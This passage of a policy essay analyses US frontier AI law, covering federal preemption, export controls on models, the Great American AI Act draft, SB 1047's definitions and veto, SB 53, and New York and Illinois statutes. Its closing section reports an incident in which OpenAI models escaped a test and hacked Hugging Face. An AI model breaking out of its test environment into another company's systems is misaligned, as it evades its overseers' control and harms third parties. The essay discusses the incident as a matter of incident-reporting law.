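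In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), his earlier analysis of a leaked draft, Bullock also suggested that states could challenge the decision as arbitrary under general administrative law. By December he had found that the broadband statute exempts such decisions from that law and strongly favors the government in court. A state, especially a poor rural one, might also drop a bill rather than wait years for its money.

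The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The commission regulates telecommunications, and Bullock doubted that it had any power over AI. In 2024 he had warned that the end of *Chevron* would weaken agencies trying to regulate AI, and it also weakens an agency trying to override state regulations.

The Federal Trade Commission was to argue that laws against algorithmic discrimination force companies to deceive consumers. Bullock called Colorado's law "pretty bad" but found nothing in it that required false answers. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn likewise expected little practical effect in the short and medium term. It advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

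### An export order for AI models

The administration became more worried about AI risks after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew the new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all users.

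Bullock and colleagues had identified this tool two years earlier but expected the main legal fight to be about free speech. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raises a more basic objection. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

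The essay's argument seems stronger under the text of the existing rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copycat model on a huge number of Fable's answers. But people can also reverse-engineer a program's source code from its machine-readable code, and the rules do not treat sharing machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A company sued on 23 June, and a week later Commerce withdrew the requirement (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market in a day with a confidential letter, which is close to what Ball had feared.

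### The Great American AI Act

Congress could instead pass a new law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the country needed a clear national framework to protect the public and support innovation.

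A draft federal bill would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body, into a regulator with $100 million a year. It would require frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

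Bullock most liked the power to write detailed rules. Commerce could set a minimum quality for safety plans, so a company could not comply with a few vague pages. The center could license auditors and police their conflicts of interest. Without such rules, auditors who depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient with them. LawAI had recommended this kind of explicit delegation in 2024.

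The draft was less clear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The center might try to settle this with its general rulemaking power, but Bullock wanted Congress to specify the penalty because courts had become skeptical of agencies' broad claims of authority. He also wanted protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers that involve no violation of law.

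In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does as well as how a state labels it. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same logic, courts could strike down a state rule about how chatbots treat children if companies could meet it only by retraining their models.

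Supporters of preemption worry about a patchwork of conflicting state rules. In *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Pelican Institute argued that this would stall innovation, though it also found the draft's own compliance demands too strict. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer attributed America's lead in computing to Congress's light national approach to the internet in the 1990s. The patchwork argument has some merit for rules about training, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and the strictest state could set the standard for everyone. It is weaker where state laws require nearly the same documents, as the main frontier safety laws do.

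Bullock would accept replacing those laws with stronger federal versions. He mainly objected to blocking laws that states had not yet written. States have passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has, so a broad ban could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026 while the risks grew. Child safety advocates would also lose state protections without getting federal ones.

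The dispute over preemption could defeat the whole effort. *Congress needs an AI framework now*, an opinion article published in Fortune in August 2026, urged legislators not to let preemption block measures they otherwise needed. Bullock wanted Congress to preempt state laws one narrow issue at a time. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the whistleblower and audit provisions, but the preemption clause would remain.

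## Which models the law should cover, the veto and later state laws

A law about frontier models has to make clear which models it covers. If the definition is vague, some developers will follow rules that don't apply to them, and others will break the law without realizing it. Bullock and Arnold's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* addresses this problem but takes no position on how strict the rules should be. LawAI lists the paper under September 2024, but it describes SB 1047 as recently vetoed, so Bullock and Arnold must have finished or revised it after Newsom's decision on 29 September.

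### Compute, capability and the alternatives

The simplest test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law applies, and regulators can check the figure afterward. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, developers can build very capable models below a fixed threshold. The number of parameters and the size of the training dataset have similar strengths and weaknesses, but they track performance less closely.

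A law could instead cover models based on their tested capabilities, an approach that would hold up better as training became more efficient. But nobody has good benchmarks for everything a general-purpose model can do. Developers also can't test a model until it exists, which is too late for rules that apply before training, such as SB 1047's requirement to have cybersecurity protections in place.

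Defining models by risk would let a law exclude models that are highly capable but harmless, but it is the hardest option to apply because methods for evaluating safety are still immature.

Bullock and Arnold also considered a novelty test, based on how US law treats chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have already manufactured in the country, and anything not on the list counts as new and faces extra controls. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it well, though someone would have to decide when that had happened. The 10^26 threshold already served as a novelty test to a small extent in 2024, since the most capable models of the time had used at most half that much compute.

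The setting in which people use a model can matter too. Some harms grow with the number of users, and a model reserved for the military raises different problems from a public chatbot. Bullock and Arnold thought this information was useful but usually not enough by itself.

### The two versions of "covered model"

The broad definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Commerce Department was to turn this definition into technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until it did, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

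The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold after considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum cost, so a model had to exceed both limits. Retraining a covered model would also have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

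Two imaginary future models show how much this mattered. Model A takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train but costs only $60 million, because chips have become cheaper. Model B takes 5 × 10^25 operations but performs as well as a 2024 model trained with just over 10^26 operations, because its developer found a better training method.

| Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered |
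| SB 1047, final text | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110, temporary definition | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |

The cost floor made no difference at first, since training with more than 10^26 operations already cost over $100 million in 2024. Bullock and Arnold explained that the May text was meant to cover capable models that needed little compute, while the final text was meant to exclude models that had become cheap to train. The change would have helped smaller companies, but it is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when it becomes cheaper to train.

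### Keeping the threshold up to date

In June, the California State Assembly privacy committee's amendments proposed letting the planned Frontier Model Division revise the definition from 2027. The final bill instead required the Government Operations Agency to issue new compute thresholds every year for both original training and retraining. If the agency missed the first deadline, 1 January 2027, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

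This power was narrow. The agency could change the compute thresholds, but it could not restore the performance test, and the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. Model A would therefore have remained outside the law whatever the agency did. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to cover Model B, but Model B would probably still have fallen below the cost threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, half as many cost $50 million. The gap between Model B's cost and the threshold would probably have widened, because computing has historically become cheaper and the inflation adjustment would usually have raised the threshold.

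The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls had little effect. An agency can't fix an obsolete measure if it only has the power to adjust the limit.

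Federal agencies also update rules slowly. A revision can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. An agency can sometimes skip parts of it for "good cause", as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule on chip sales to China took effect.

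Congress would also need to consider the nondelegation doctrine, which stops it from handing its lawmaking power to agencies. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935, and even vague guidance to an agency currently satisfies it. But Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in 2019. If the Court adopted one, a law that let an agency define "frontier model" might have to state what the definition should achieve. SB 1047 would be a reasonable example to follow, since it required the agency to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm.

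### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also feared that the bill would hold back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

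Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with the technology. He noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believed in oversight of massive corporations.

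Newsom's point about small models was fair, and it also applied to the May version. That version's performance test relied on benchmarks of general ability. A small model built to design viruses might score badly on those and still be dangerous. Biden's order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, which California could have copied. Still, missing some dangerous models isn't a strong reason to leave the large ones unregulated, especially when a later law could cover the rest.

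His complaint about basic functions seems weaker. A general-purpose model isn't used in just one setting, since one customer may ask it to summarize an email and another may ask it to help attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, size determined which developers had to look for serious risks, but the safeguards they needed depended on what they found. A developer that found little risk would have had less to do, but would still have had to pay for a written protocol and yearly audits.

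Newsom demanded that the law keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention the annual threshold updates, which were the bill's main way of doing so. He could have argued that the agency had no power to change the cost floor.

### Comments on scope

In April 2025, besides advising Newsom's expert group on liability, LawAI's staff commented on which models a law should cover and on whistleblowers. In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) again presented these comments as their own views.

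Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defended compute as "an excellent initial filter". They said that models trained with more compute were generally more capable, with exceptions for some specialized models. They said this was still true of models that use extra compute after training to improve their answers, because when two models use the same amount of that compute, the one with more training tends to do better. They accepted that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but compared it to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66.

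They recommended combining compute with tests of capability, which track risk more closely. This only partly answers Newsom, because if compute is the first filter, a small but dangerous model never reaches the capability test. To catch it, the law would need to cover models that met *either* condition, as the EU does, but many more developers would then have to wonder whether they were covered. The compute filter makes most sense for a law that deliberately targets the largest general-purpose models and leaves specialized ones to other rules.

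Arnold and Bernardo also wanted legislators to rely less on a single cut-off. They suggested that a law could exempt small businesses, give them lighter duties, or release a model from some duties after months of use without serious problems. They thought current open-source systems were clearly beneficial overall and could be exempt. But they wanted regulators to be able to narrow that exemption if there was evidence that open models had materially increased a specific risk and that milder restrictions would not work.

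Their main concern was updating, which they called "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". To reassure people who feared that an agency would extend its own powers, they suggested stating the law's purpose, reviewing the definition on a fixed schedule, and specifying the evidence the agency must consider. They warned that legislators tend to leave out provisions for updating, which they said were "notably absent" from the final draft of SB 1047 except for inflation.

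That is wrong, because the final text required yearly updates to the compute thresholds, and the definition paper that Arnold had co-written described this power accurately. The comment would have been correct about the dollar amounts alone, which may be what Arnold and Bernardo had in mind. SB 1047 included much of what they recommended. It named an agency to do the updating, set an annual schedule, stated the purpose of the updates, and directed the agency to consider federal thresholds, the compute used by models already identified as dangerous, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers.

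### Comments on whistleblowers

The draft report supported protecting employees who warn of dangers even when nobody has broken the law, but it seemed to limit this protection to reports of conduct that violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that this limit would discourage companies from adopting strict safety policies, because every new promise would give employees another protected reason to report the company. They suggested using the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

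They also noted that the draft had overlooked California's whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which already protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government or inside their company. A new law for AI workers would therefore be largely redundant unless it protected reports of dangers that broke no law.

Bullock and Arnold thought handling the reports well might matter even more than preventing retaliation. They proposed a secure state hotline or office, with procedures for passing information to officials who could act on it. Careful handling would also benefit companies by making their trade secrets less likely to leak to competitors.

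There is no evidence that the scope or whistleblower comments changed the final report. The report's acknowledgments (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) do not list Arnold, Bernardo or Bullock among the draft's reviewers, though the list may cover only people consulted before the draft came out. The working group's own influence is much clearer. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that new provisions of SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations.

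### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the law covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and classes developers as "large" if they and their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. So Newsom accepted the compute threshold he had criticized in SB 1047, but in a law with lighter duties that relied mainly on disclosure.

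SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so it would cover Model A but not Model B. A rich company can't avoid the law by training a model cheaply, though a start-up with little revenue has fewer duties even if its model is just as capable. Arnold and Bernardo had recommended lighter duties for smaller companies, but no source connects this part of SB 53 to their recommendation.

SB 53 has weaker updating provisions than SB 1047. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definitions, but legislators would have to pass any change because no agency has the power to change the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo had predicted that California's AI laws would probably leave out updating. They were only partly right about SB 53, since it requires a yearly review.

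Industry was more divided over SB 53 than it had been over SB 1047. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. Late amendments kept the public from seeing developers' risk assessments of models they use internally, though the state's Office of Emergency Services would receive confidential summaries. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed which employees qualified for whistleblower protection. SB 1047 had extended its protections to contractors and unpaid advisers.

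### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, based her rewrite of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been urging the state to follow California more closely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws cover similar models and companies. New York's law, however, exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. It also makes developers register and gives them less time to report safety incidents, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

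Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Dunne (2026) describes it in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set of state laws. The act requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction does. SB 1047 would have introduced such audits in California in 2026.

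AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. An outdated definition does less harm in a transparency law, since a company wrongly covered mostly has extra paperwork. But if the definition misses a dangerous model, the public still gets no disclosures about it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

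LawAI's work on state frontier bills in 2024 seems to have been limited to California. The definition paper compares SB 1047 only with Biden's order and the EU's law, and there is no known LawAI publication from that year on another state's frontier bill. By April 2025 Bullock and Arnold were citing whistleblower bills in Illinois and Colorado as well as SB 53.

### Which incidents companies must report

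SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

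SB 1047 might have covered the incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into another company's systems. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The definition did not require that anyone had already been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the incident was close to what the bill's drafters were worried about.

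In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October LawAI published Bullock's proposals, *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.
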